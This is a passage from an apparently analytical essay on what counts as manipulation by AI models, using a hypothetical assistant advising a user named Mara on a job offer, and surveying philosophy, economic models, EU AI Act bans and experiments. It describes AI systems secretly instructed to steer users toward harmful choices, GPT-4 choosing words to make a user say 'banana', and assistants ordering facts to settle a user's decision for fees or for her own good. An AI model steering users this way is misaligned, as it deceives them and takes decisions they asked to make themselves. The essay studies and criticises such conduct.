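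Neither influence depends on ignorance, so neither meets Strudler's condition. This suggests a test for Mara's assistant. If people would still accept 80% of the time after learning what the salary opening does, its effect doesn't depend on being hidden. If the figure would fall to 55%, much of its effect depends on their not knowing. The result doesn't change when the assistant's forecasts improve, which is an advantage over the definition based on what she could easily notice. But guilt trips would pass the test, and so would any steering that still works after a warning.

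*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides the clearest evidence of an influence that stops working once it is disclosed. In the study, 488 Americans asked an AI system for advice on a topic they chose. The system, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the system's third reply, the others saw a notice that the system could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could open a labelled reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

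Participants rated a statement before and after the conversation, on the same 0-to-100 scale as in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the view the system was promoting. Those who saw the disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The disclosures protected participants without requiring them to argue with the system. About 40% of these participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the system's motives.

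The disclosures lowered people's ratings of how ethical the system was by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. This is some protection, but a user can recognize bad advice as biased and still take it. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that disclosing an adviser's bias can backfire, because people may feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

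The study also can't show whether the disclosures made people more discerning or just more suspicious, because every participant talked to a manipulative system and none had the chance to wrongly reject good advice from an honest one. Mara's discount of 7 would look like excellent protection in such an experiment, because all the advice was bad.

The interface also had help it would not have in ordinary use, because the system had to choose its tactic and hidden motive before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics and motives from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model doing the same job scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels. The system that wrote these replies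 had been instructed to use recognizable tactics such as flattery and false scarcity. A detector working from the text alone would have even less to find in a true paragraph about Mara's salary placed before a true paragraph about her father.

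## Manipulation as exploiting unequal information

The assistant can steer Mara because it knows, and she doesn't, that opening with the salary makes her much more likely to accept. In the information-asymmetry account, exploiting this kind of advantage is what makes an influence manipulative. The idea is familiar in political theory. Noggle quotes Keith Dowding as saying that the most discussed form of manipulation in the literature is restricting or affecting the information people receive. The account also seems to fit out-prediction well, because one side by definition knows something the other doesn't.

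### Three kinds of advantage

An assistant might know more than Mara about the world, for example that her new employer is about to close the office she would work in. It might know more about Mara herself, such as how she usually feels a year after a big change. Or it might know more about its own influence, such as how the order of paragraphs affects people's decisions.

Someone can have one of these advantages without the others. An estate agent may know that a house floods but have only just met the buyer. An old friend may know that Mara says yes too quickly but not know how to slow her down. A copywriter may know which headline sells without knowing any of the readers.

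Some of these advantages are easier to remove than others. The assistant can tell Mara about the office in one sentence. It can't always share its forecast of her choice, because hearing the forecast can make it wrong. People often learn how influence works from one another. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen gives the example of prices like $9.99, which many shoppers see through because the press has discussed them. A message written for one person doesn't get this kind of public discussion.

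### Why knowing more is not enough

A good maths teacher has all three advantages: she knows the subject, which mistakes a pupil tends to make, and which example will clear them up. Nobody thinks she manipulates her pupils by explaining fractions well. Patients go to doctors because doctors know more than they do, and Mara asked her assistant for the same reason. So the account needs something besides unequal information.

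A teacher also uses an information advantage, so "exploiting" one must mean more than using it if the word is to distinguish manipulation from teaching. If it means using the advantage unfairly, we still need to know which uses are unfair.

Joel Rudinow gave a more specific definition in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined manipulation as influencing people through deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness". In his main example, a man called Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, lets the police talk him down, and returns with a police escort who recommend keeping him overnight. He has deceived the police, who don't know he staged this, but he has also manipulated the admitting officer, who knows what he is doing and has to admit him anyway. People can therefore manipulate others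 without any advantage in information, at least if they can change the other person's situation, which an assistant that only answers questions can't do.

A test for playing on a weakness would cover too much, though it is a plausible addition. If an assistant keeps its answer short because Mara stops reading after three facts, it uses a weakness, just like one that leaves out any mention of her father to get her to go. Tegan Cohen describes an app that helps people stop smoking through peer pressure and emotional appeals. The app works on their weaknesses, but they know that and share its goal. Better forecasts also reveal more weaknesses, so more of an assistant's answers would count as manipulative even if they stayed the same.

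Another possible addition is a conflict of interest, so that influencers manipulate people only if they use what those people don't know for ends that conflict with those people's own. This definition excludes the teacher and includes an estate agent who keeps quiet about the floods. Two economic models help to show how much each half of the definition contributes.

### A conflict of interest without unequal information

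In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a persuader can gain even if the other person reasons perfectly and knows that he chose her information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, but neither knows which ones.

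The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows his choices, and he must report the full result truthfully. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Let x be the share of innocent defendants it incriminates. By Bayes's rule, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

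0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, so 0.7x can be at most 0.3, and x can be at most 3/7. With x = 3/7, the share of defendants she convicts is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Out of 100 defendants, the test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. No other design could produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

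The prosecutor hides nothing, and the judge reasons correctly. Yet the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 of the 100 defendants. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

Under the information-asymmetry account this isn't manipulation, even with the conflict of interest, because the prosecutor knows nothing that the judge doesn't. That seems right. He has been unfair to 30 innocent people, but his power over the judge comes from deciding what she can find out, and she knows he has that power. An assistant has a similar power when it decides what to look up for Mara. Unlike the prosecutor, it could also read ten reviews of her new employer and mention only three.

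However, the prosecutor does need to know the judge well. Robertson extends the example to a judge who is especially averse to convicting the innocent, and shows that the prosecutor's success depends on knowing precisely how averse she is. If she needs to be 75% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best test leads to 40 convictions, of 30 guilty and 10 innocent people. With the original test, she would convict nobody, because an incriminating result would make her only 50% sure.

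Suppose that half of all judges are of this stricter kind. A prosecutor who can't tell which kind he faces does best to design for the strict ones, and gets 40 convictions per hundred cases. A prosecutor who can tell gets 60 per hundred from the less strict judges and 40 from the strict ones, for an average of 50. Predicting the judge better therefore gets him ten more convictions per hundred cases, all of them of innocent people.

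### Unequal information that can help or harm

In the second model, one side does know more. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online platform that offers a user one product at a time. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0. She learns which kind she has by using it, because a bad product eventually disappoints her. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something attractive hides their faults for a while, such as beautiful graphics and easy early wins in a mobile game.

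The longer a user goes without a disappointment, the more confident she becomes that the product is good. The platform charges her whatever she currently thinks it is worth. Before big data, the platform knows no more than she does. With big data, it can tell from the behaviour of similar users which products start out glossy. She doesn't realize this, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer her.

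Suppose that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. The user will pay 0.50 for any of them. The platform knows that product A is glossy and product B isn't. Only bad products are glossy in the model, so A is worthless. The probability that B is good is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

She pays 0.50 whether the platform offers her A or B, but B is worth 0.67 on average and A is worth nothing.

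The platform earns 0.50 at first in either case, so its choice depends on what happens later. If gloss lasts for years, the platform offers A, because A won't disappoint her for a long time and she will pay more for it as her confidence grows. B is riskier to sell in that case, since it has one chance in three of being bad and no gloss to hide that. If gloss wears off within days, the platform offers B, because A will soon disappoint her and B probably never will.

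Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that big data makes users better off on average if gloss fades quickly enough, and worse off if it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise either way. Where gloss lasts, more products can make users worse off, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one. In the example, a quarter of products are glossy, so the chance that at least one of two products is glossy is 44%. With ten products it is 94%, and an assistant can word an answer in far more than ten ways.

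The platform has the same knowledge and the user the same ignorance in both cases, but the platform helps her in one and harms her in the other. So unequal information can't be what distinguishes manipulation from help. Acemoglu and colleagues use "behavioral manipulation" only when the platform harms the user, which would leave out Mara's case.

These results depend on the user's naivety. If she knew what the platform could see, she could treat an offer of any product except the one she already thought best as a trick, and the platform could not then use its data. That would protect her from A, but it would also stop the platform from guiding her to B when she thought less of it.

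Regulators may have the same trouble as users. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of this research published by the Brookings Institution, warns that it isn't clear how they could design rules without access to the platform's detailed information. Makhdoumi told Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, that competition between platforms could even make things worse, because a user who joins several platforms gives each of them the same data to exploit.

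### When the assistant always knows more

An assistant that predicts Mara's choices better than she does keeps that advantage even when she asks for a dinner recipe, because it can better predict what she will cook. If using this advantage were enough for manipulation, almost every conversation in which the assistant drew on what it knew about her would be manipulative. An answer that wasn't manipulative last year could also become manipulative this year just because the assistant had become more accurate.

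In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation more narrowly, as deceptive influence that goes against the target's "putative will". Noggle explains this as the decision the target would have made without the manipulation. An assistant can estimate that decision with a plain forecast. If a user would have declined nine times in ten, an opening that gets her to accept clearly goes against her putative will. But Mara's plain forecast is 50%, so neither opening clearly goes against hers. People often ask for advice because they haven't decided, and Goodin's definition doesn't protect them while they are undecided.

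A conflict-of-interest clause works much better in ordinary cases. Suppose the assistant's developer earned a fee from Mara's new employer. However well the assistant could predict Mara, the clause would count mentioning the salary first to collect the fee as manipulation, but it wouldn't count giving her a good recipe.

The hard case for this clause is a well-meaning assistant. Suppose it concludes that Mara would be happier in the new city and mentions the salary first to get her to move, though it gains nothing if she does. Its interests don't conflict with hers, so under this version of the account it hasn't manipulated her. But it made the decision for her when she had asked for help making it.

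In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from returning. He may well be justified, but it would still have been better to find another way. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that someone who manipulates you for your own good has made your happiness his goal, but still imposes that goal on you instead of leaving you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Tegan Cohen likewise thinks that benevolent manipulation takes away people's chance to reflect on the manipulator's aims, though it may be justified in exceptional cases.

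There is probably a conflict of interest after all, because Mara has an interest in making up her own mind. But counting that interest makes the clause useless as part of a definition of manipulation. To apply the clause, we would first have to know which influences stop people from making up their own minds, and we needed the definition to identify those influences.

### Duties of loyalty

The law already deals with many relationships in which one side knows much more than the other. Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must act in the interests of the people who rely on them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. His proposal suits an assistant that predicts its user better than the user does, because it accepts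 that the company knows more and restricts how it may use that knowledge.

A loyal assistant could not accept a fee to mention the salary first. But Lina Khan and David Pozen questioned in 2019 whether companies could be loyal to their users, since directors already have duties to shareholders and a business built on advertising often profits at its users' expense. This conflict of interest is smaller when people pay for an assistant directly, although its developer may still gain if they come to depend on it.

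Loyalty doesn't solve the problem of the well-meaning assistant, however, because an assistant that steers Mara for her own good is being loyal. So is a doctor who frames the odds to get a patient to make the decision the doctor thinks is right. Medicine has a separate rule against this. Informed consent requires the doctor to explain the options and leave the choice to the patient. A lawyer also advises on whether to settle a case, but the client decides. These rules are about who makes the decision, and an adviser can break them while serving the client's interests.

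Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary. Her view fits Mara's case well, because Mara asked for advice but didn't give the assistant permission to settle the question for her. Still, the rule "leave the choice to the user" is too vague for an assistant. If the assistant mentions the salary first to get Mara to take the job, she is still the one who accepts it. The rule would have to define what counts as leaving her the choice when the assistant knows what she will do after each answer it could give.

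### What European law prohibits

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bear on manipulation. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. One ban covers techniques and sets four conditions. The table applies those conditions to an assistant that mentions the salary first to get Mara to accept.

| What the ban requires | Mara's case |
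|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable |
| This appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since everything she reads is true |
| The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | True of at least 30 in every 100 people like her, compared with silence |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | No, since either city might suit her |

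The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. In Recital 29, significant harm mainly means an important adverse effect on people's health or finances.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, try to define "informed decision" more precisely. They say it requires comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. A court couldn't use this definition to decide whether an answer was manipulative, because it would have to know that already. And if people have to understand how the AI influences them, hardly anyone could make an informed decision with the help of an assistant that predicts them better than they predict themselves.

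The other ban is closer to the information-asymmetry account because it covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. But it counts only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, as EPR reports, and it also requires significant harm. If Mara were deep in debt, opening with the salary might exploit her economic situation, but her guilt about leaving her father isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

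The European Parliament wanted a broader ban, and its draft of June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues quote, also mentioned "known or predicted personality traits". That would have covered much of what an assistant can infer from years of messages, but the final law leaves out that phrase. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a comment on an earlier draft, proposed also counting harm to people's autonomy. That might have covered Mara's case, but courts would then have had to decide when influence harms autonomy, which is no easier than defining manipulation.

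Tegan Cohen criticized the Commission's original 2021 draft, which banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups made vulnerable by age or disability. Cohen argued that the real danger is AI's growing ability to find an individual's weaknesses, while the draft treated everyone outside the listed groups as if they had none. The draft also required physical or psychological harm, which is hard to show that a machine-learning system caused. This requirement leaves out damage that builds up across many people, as when manipulation of voters undermines an election.

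The final law addresses some of these objections. It also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it no longer limits the harm to physical or psychological injury. But the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities still covers only a short list of them, and the harm now has to be significant.

The European Commission published a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) in February 2025, and the guidelines are dated 29 July 2025. The Commission described them as non-binding when it announced the draft in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

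Both bans are still in force in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed some other obligations, but it did not roll back anything that already applied, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. The regulation also added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

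The new bans take a different approach from the ones on manipulation. According to the regulation's preamble, they cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a ban on manipulation the same way, requiring a developer to act if its model kept giving manipulative answers, even without proof that a particular user suffered significant harm. But regulators often cannot tell whether an answer is manipulative just by reading it, whereas they can usually tell whether an image is sexual by looking at it.

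## Accounts based on why the assistant chose its words

The bypassing, hidden-influence and information-asymmetry accounts mostly concern an answer's effect on Mara, or what she doesn't know about it. Another kind of account is based on how the assistant selected the answer, which an auditor can't tell from the text alone.

### Influence that disregards reasons

Klenk rejects the hidden-influence account and defines manipulation as careless influence. On his definition, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do so. They would have used the same method even if it had revealed none, though they don't have to be aware of this.

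A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it makes people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognize those reasons. It can do this by evoking feelings, as the frightening pictures on cigarette packets may. A father who makes his daughter feel guilty because guilt works is manipulating her, even though she can see what he is doing.

The definition also classes parents as manipulative when they hurry a toddler into a coat without explaining why. They care about the child's reasons for wearing it, but not about revealing those reasons. Much ordinary selling counts as manipulation too. Klenk accepts these results because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but a developer who used his definition would need another rule for deciding which cases to forbid.

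Klenk's definition allows an assistant to steer a user by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose the assistant wants Mara to accept but insists on giving her real reasons. It shows her the salary, the interesting work and the trouble of moving, and leaves out her father and her friends. The assistant cares whether its method reveals reasons for accepting, which is all the definition requires, but it has still settled her decision for her. Elsewhere Klenk describes the right kind of care as helping people to assess their situation adequately, which would rule out such a one-sided selection. But he also thinks a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without manipulating anyone. Mara's case is different because people expect a poster to give one side, whereas she is relying on the assistant for both.

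### Whether a machine can have an aim

Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most AI systems did not understand cause and effect, let alone what counts as a reason for something. If he was right, every attempt by a machine to influence someone would be manipulative, and we could not use his definition to tell an assistant's good answers from its bad ones.

Carroll and colleagues try to describe a machine's aims without claiming anything about its inner life. They analyse manipulation by AI in terms of four features: incentives and intent, which concern the system, and covertness and harm, which concern the person affected. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

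An incentive alone is not enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues also describe a problem with leaving intent out of the definition. A system that is still trying actions at random might once send a covert and harmful message that its reward happens to favour. This looks like an accident, but a definition based only on incentive, covertness and harm would call it manipulation.

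According to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors think manipulation can be defined without intent. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them. It learns to show extremist propaganda alongside adverts for guns, because both sympathizers and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer never intended this, and the algorithm doesn't seem to have intentions, but it still seems to manipulate viewers.

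A definition of manipulation that only dropped the intent requirement would cover too much. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that a behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning helps to explain why it occurs. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching, but the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks like his ex-partner.

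A machine can therefore manipulate people without human-like intentions, possibly because of how it was trained. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that other researchers had trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of the program, the program ignored it and carried on to the end. Rewards for collecting the coin had taught the program to run right, not to seek the coin. An assistant rewarded whenever users accepted job offers might likewise open with the salary out of habit, without predicting anything.

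### What the assistant would have sent otherwise

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

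The same idea gives a test for Mara's assistant. We ask whether it would have sent a different answer if it had predicted or preferred a different choice, with her question and the facts unchanged. If so, it based its answer on the choice it predicted, and on this account it manipulated her. To cover habits, we also have to ask whether the assistant would have learned to answer this way if such answers had not led people to make that choice.

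Suppose the assistant can also forecast how well Mara will understand her situation after each answer. It scores her understanding out of 100, using questions such as how much the job pays after rent and how much help her father needs. One version of the assistant picks the answer with the highest score, and another picks the answer most likely to get her to accept. The table gives both versions' forecasts for Mara before and after she becomes suspicious of sales pitches.

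| Answer | Understanding | Accepts, if suspicious | Accepts, originally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the salary | 60 | 45% | 80% |
| Opens with her father | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| Plain table | 75 | 55% | 55% |
| Says nothing | 40 | 50% | 50% |

If Mara is suspicious, both versions send the same plain table. With the original forecasts, the version that selects answers to get her to accept would have opened with the salary. If its goal had been to get her to decline, it would have opened with her father. The version that ranks answers by understanding would have sent the table in every case.

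This difference remains even if the forecasts are perfect. Suppose both versions predict with certainty that Mara will accept after reading the table. The version that ranks by understanding would still have sent it if it had predicted with certainty that she would decline. It foresees her choice, as Bob foresees the loss of the car, but her choice is not why it sends the table. So an assistant can send a message and foresee its effect without choosing that effect, contrary to the argument that a good predictor can't avoid manipulating. Better forecasting also doesn't make an innocent answer manipulative, as long as the assistant keeps choosing answers for the same reason.

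The test also explains a case that is difficult for the bypassing account. Mara knows that her reasons for staying and going balance, and the assistant mentions her friends last to get her to stay. This is manipulation even if she makes no mistake, because the assistant would have put something else last if it had wanted her to go.

Real assistants may have mixed motives. Suppose one adds half a point to an answer's understanding score for every percentage point of acceptance. With the original forecasts, the plain table gets

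75 + 0.5 × 55 = 102.5,

and the salary opening gets

60 + 0.5 × 80 = 100.

The assistant sends the table, as it would if Mara were suspicious. An auditor who compared only these two situations would conclude that the assistant has no preference about what she chooses. The assistant would switch to the salary opening only if the forecast for that opening rose above 85%. An auditor therefore has to test large changes or compare answers that are equally clear. If Mara would understand two answers equally well, even a tiny preference about her choice determines which one she gets.

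### Trying the test on language models

Ward and colleagues tried a version of their method on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, it agreed, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it was evidently choosing its words for their effect on what the user said.

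In another conversation, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided they weren't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

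The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an assistant that cared only about informing the user would also have changed its answer. Telling the assistant the outcome changes what the user needs to know as well as what the assistant can still influence. A user whose ambulance is already coming doesn't need advice to call one. If Mara wrote that she had accepted the job, any sensible assistant would stop comparing the two cities and help her plan the move.

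One of the GPT-4 conversations shows how badly the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions at a user's request, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to do it. A more likely explanation, which Ward and colleagues consider, is that the remark led GPT-4 to recognize the dangerous content.

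*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into multiple-choice benchmarks. In one question, a user has a headache, and the model might suggest a painkiller. The model is then given the question again, but this time the user has already taken one. It scores a point for intending to help if it picks a helpful reply the first time and a different helpful reply the second time. Larger models generally did better, and GPT-4 and the larger Claude models came close to a perfect score.

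Another benchmark tested whether models would take unethical steps towards a goal, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get the boss's job for the user. Llama-13b-chat, a small model from Meta, had the lowest score for intending such steps, but it typically chose the unethical option even when the goal no longer required it. It scored low because it didn't adapt its behaviour to the goal, so a test of intent can't replace a test of how a model behaves.

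For Mara's assistant, the experimenter would need to change the forecast of her choice without changing her question or her needs. This is hard to do by rewriting her message. It may be easier to change the model's goal, or to find and alter the model's internal representation of the forecast. Ward and colleagues prove that a system's intentions can be inferred exactly from its behaviour if it always adapts in the best way for its goal and changes its behaviour only when it has something to gain. Language models may not meet these conditions, and they also vary their wording at random, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of intention.

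### Explaining something without steering the listener

Byrnes considers a similar proposal, in which the AI gives people relevant information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but rejects it. For him, the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doubts that an AI could explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it. He would prefer something like a disagreeable nerd, who notices when people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI plans how to change people's beliefs, which partly determine what they want.

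The test allows most of this. If an assistant ranks answers by how well Mara would understand them, its ranking depends heavily on what she believes, and it can try one explanation after another until she follows, as a good maths teacher would.

Byrnes's point about beliefs and desires is harder to answer. Suppose the assistant learns that Mara's new employer is about to close the office where she would work. Once she understands this, she will almost certainly decline the job. The assistant can't aim for her to understand this without foreseeing her choice, and an experimenter could hardly change the assistant's forecast of what she will understand without also changing its forecast of what she will choose.

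In such cases we can imagine different facts instead. If the office were about to expand, the assistant would know that this news would make her more likely to accept. If it would still try just as hard to get the news across, its effort depends on how important the news is, and it isn't trying to keep her at home. If it would repeat the bad news three times but mention equally important good news only once, it is probably steering her.

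This comparison works only if "understanding" excludes the decision itself. An assistant that wants Mara to understand that she ought to take the job is trying to get her to accept it. Byrnes's example carries less of this risk because whether a plan for making AI safe would fail is a question about the world, even if researchers who learn the answer will drop the plan. Mara's decision also depends on whether a higher salary matters more than living near her father, which is partly for her to decide.

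Someone also has to choose the questions that measure understanding. If most of them are about pay, the answer that opens with salary will score well, and an assistant that ranks answers by understanding will lead more people to choose distant cities without aiming to. If the developer chose the questions to produce that result, the assistant's answers are still selected for their effect on people's choices, even though the assistant is indifferent to those choices. But if the developer sincerely thought pay mattered most, nobody has selected answers based on the predicted choice. Under this account, the result would then be biased advice, and a developer would need another way to detect it.

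### Steering by accident

An assistant that doesn't care what Mara chooses may still determine her choice. Klenk acknowledges that his definition covers only manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. On this account, technology can manipulate people by making such injustices possible. Some users would then have grounds for complaint even when nobody was trying to steer them, but a developer would have to decide which influences are unjust.

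A simpler remedy is a separate rule to limit side effects. When several answers are about equally clear, the developer could have the assistant send the one that changes Mara's chance of accepting the least. Compared with silence, the salary opening changes it by 30 percentage points, the opening about her father by 20 and the plain table by 5. Mara's understanding has to take priority over this rule. Otherwise the assistant would not tell her that the office is closing, because the news would change her mind.

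An assistant that follows this rule uses its forecasts of her choice and might send something else if they changed, so it seems to fail the test even though it has no preference between the two cities. To distinguish it from an assistant that is steering her, we can swap "accept" and "decline" in every forecast. The chance of accepting becomes 20% after the salary opening, 70% after the opening about her father and 45% after the table, while silence stays at 50%. The cautious assistant still sends the table, because it is still only 5 points from silence. The assistant that wants her to accept switches from the salary to her father. Only the second assistant prefers one decision to the other, and the account should count that preference as manipulative.

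### When people want the assistant to take a side

Nobody wants an assistant to be indifferent to the user's choice in an emergency. If a user has chest pains and is reluctant to make a fuss, the assistant should try to get them to call an ambulance, and try different words if the first ones don't work. In doing so, it selects its words based on the choice it predicts the user will make.

"Call an ambulance now, because minutes matter" gives the user an excellent reason, so it would be strange to classify it with guilt trips. That counts against calling it justified manipulation, which is how most people would describe the tactics of the interrogator looking for a bomb.

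Using Klenk's condition, we could say that an assistant manipulates someone only if it picks its words for the choice it predicts they will lead to, and doesn't care whether they help the person understand their reasons. An assistant that says minutes matter because this is true and the user hasn't grasped it is not manipulating anyone. One that says "your children will never forgive you" because guilt works probably is, though it may be right to say it. Showing Mara only the facts that will get her to accept is still manipulation, because it gives her a distorted picture of her reasons. Putting her friends last to keep her at home is also manipulation, because the order gives her no information about them.

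The combined definition also allows honest advocacy. A friend who thinks Mara should take the job can argue for it while being fair about her reasons for staying. An assistant could do the same, but it could also forecast which fair arguments would persuade her, and she may not have asked for an advocate. People with chest pains usually want to live, so an assistant that pushes them to call an ambulance helps them do what they already want. Mara hasn't decided what she wants, so whether the assistant may argue for either city depends on whether she would accept that kind of help from it.

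## Accounts based on what the user would endorse

The endorsement test allows any kind of influence if Mara would approve of it, or of the choice it leads to, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because her answer to a question such as whether she wants an advocate may depend on when she gives it and what she knows by then. The test has at least four possible versions, based on what she would want if the assistant had said nothing, what she would choose with more information and time, what she would conclude after ideal reflection, or what she approves in advance.

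### If the assistant had said nothing

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI safety researcher Max Harms argued that the only safe design for a very capable AI is one that defers entirely to its human operators. Such an AI must not get its way by changing what the operators want, so Harms tried to write a formula for manipulation. It compares the values a person is likely to have after the AI acts with the values they would be likely to have if it did nothing. Let s be the similarity between the two, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they don't overlap at all. As long as the AI doesn't also make the person less powerful, which would raise the score,

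manipulation = 1/s − 1.

Suppose Mara, left alone, is equally likely to end up caring most about her career or most about her family, and the salary opening changes the odds to 80–20. The overlap between the two sets of odds, a simple measure of their similarity, is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The opening's score is therefore 1/0.7 − 1, or about 0.43. If the plain table changes the odds only to 55–45, the overlap is 0.95 and the score is about 0.05.

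A thoughtful conversation about philosophy that changed her odds to 80–20 would also score 0.43. Harms admits that his formula would discourage an AI from helping people to change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even if it only talked to them about the history of philosophy. But because he distinguishes people's ultimate values from their plans, the assistant could still tell Mara without penalty that her new office is about to close, which would change only her plans.

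Silence is also a poor baseline when someone else is trying to influence her. Suppose a recruiter flatters Mara every day, and she would come to care mostly about her career if the assistant said nothing. An assistant that keeps her values close to that baseline can't warn her about him. If she has asked it to block his messages, it might have to replace his flattery with its own. Harms accepts this objection and suggests comparing the assistant's action with a very short silence, as if it had frozen for a minute. The assistant could then block the recruiter, but it could also change her values slowly, as long as it didn't change them much in any one minute.

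The formula's score for the same words can also change as an AI's forecasts improve, because the probabilities in it may be the AI's own. An older assistant that expects even odds after every answer would score the salary opening 0, while a newer one would score it 0.43. An auditor could use the actual effects on people instead, but would have to measure their values as well as their choices. Harms has since warned that the theory behind the formula has a serious flaw. A minus sign in its measure of power could reward an AI for making the world terrible.

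### With more information and more time

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses a baseline that researchers could observe. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move people's choices further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning with access to all the relevant public information and enough time to think, given how hard the question is. The informed Mara advises the actual one. For example, she might tell the actual Mara to visit the city before deciding, although the informed Mara would not need to go herself.

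Tarsney doesn't assume that people in these conditions understand everything they read, or even reason well. If the conditions required perfect rationality, someone would have to decide what was rational. A developer could then justify hiding the side effects of vaccines by arguing that this would lead people to the rational belief that vaccines are generally safe.

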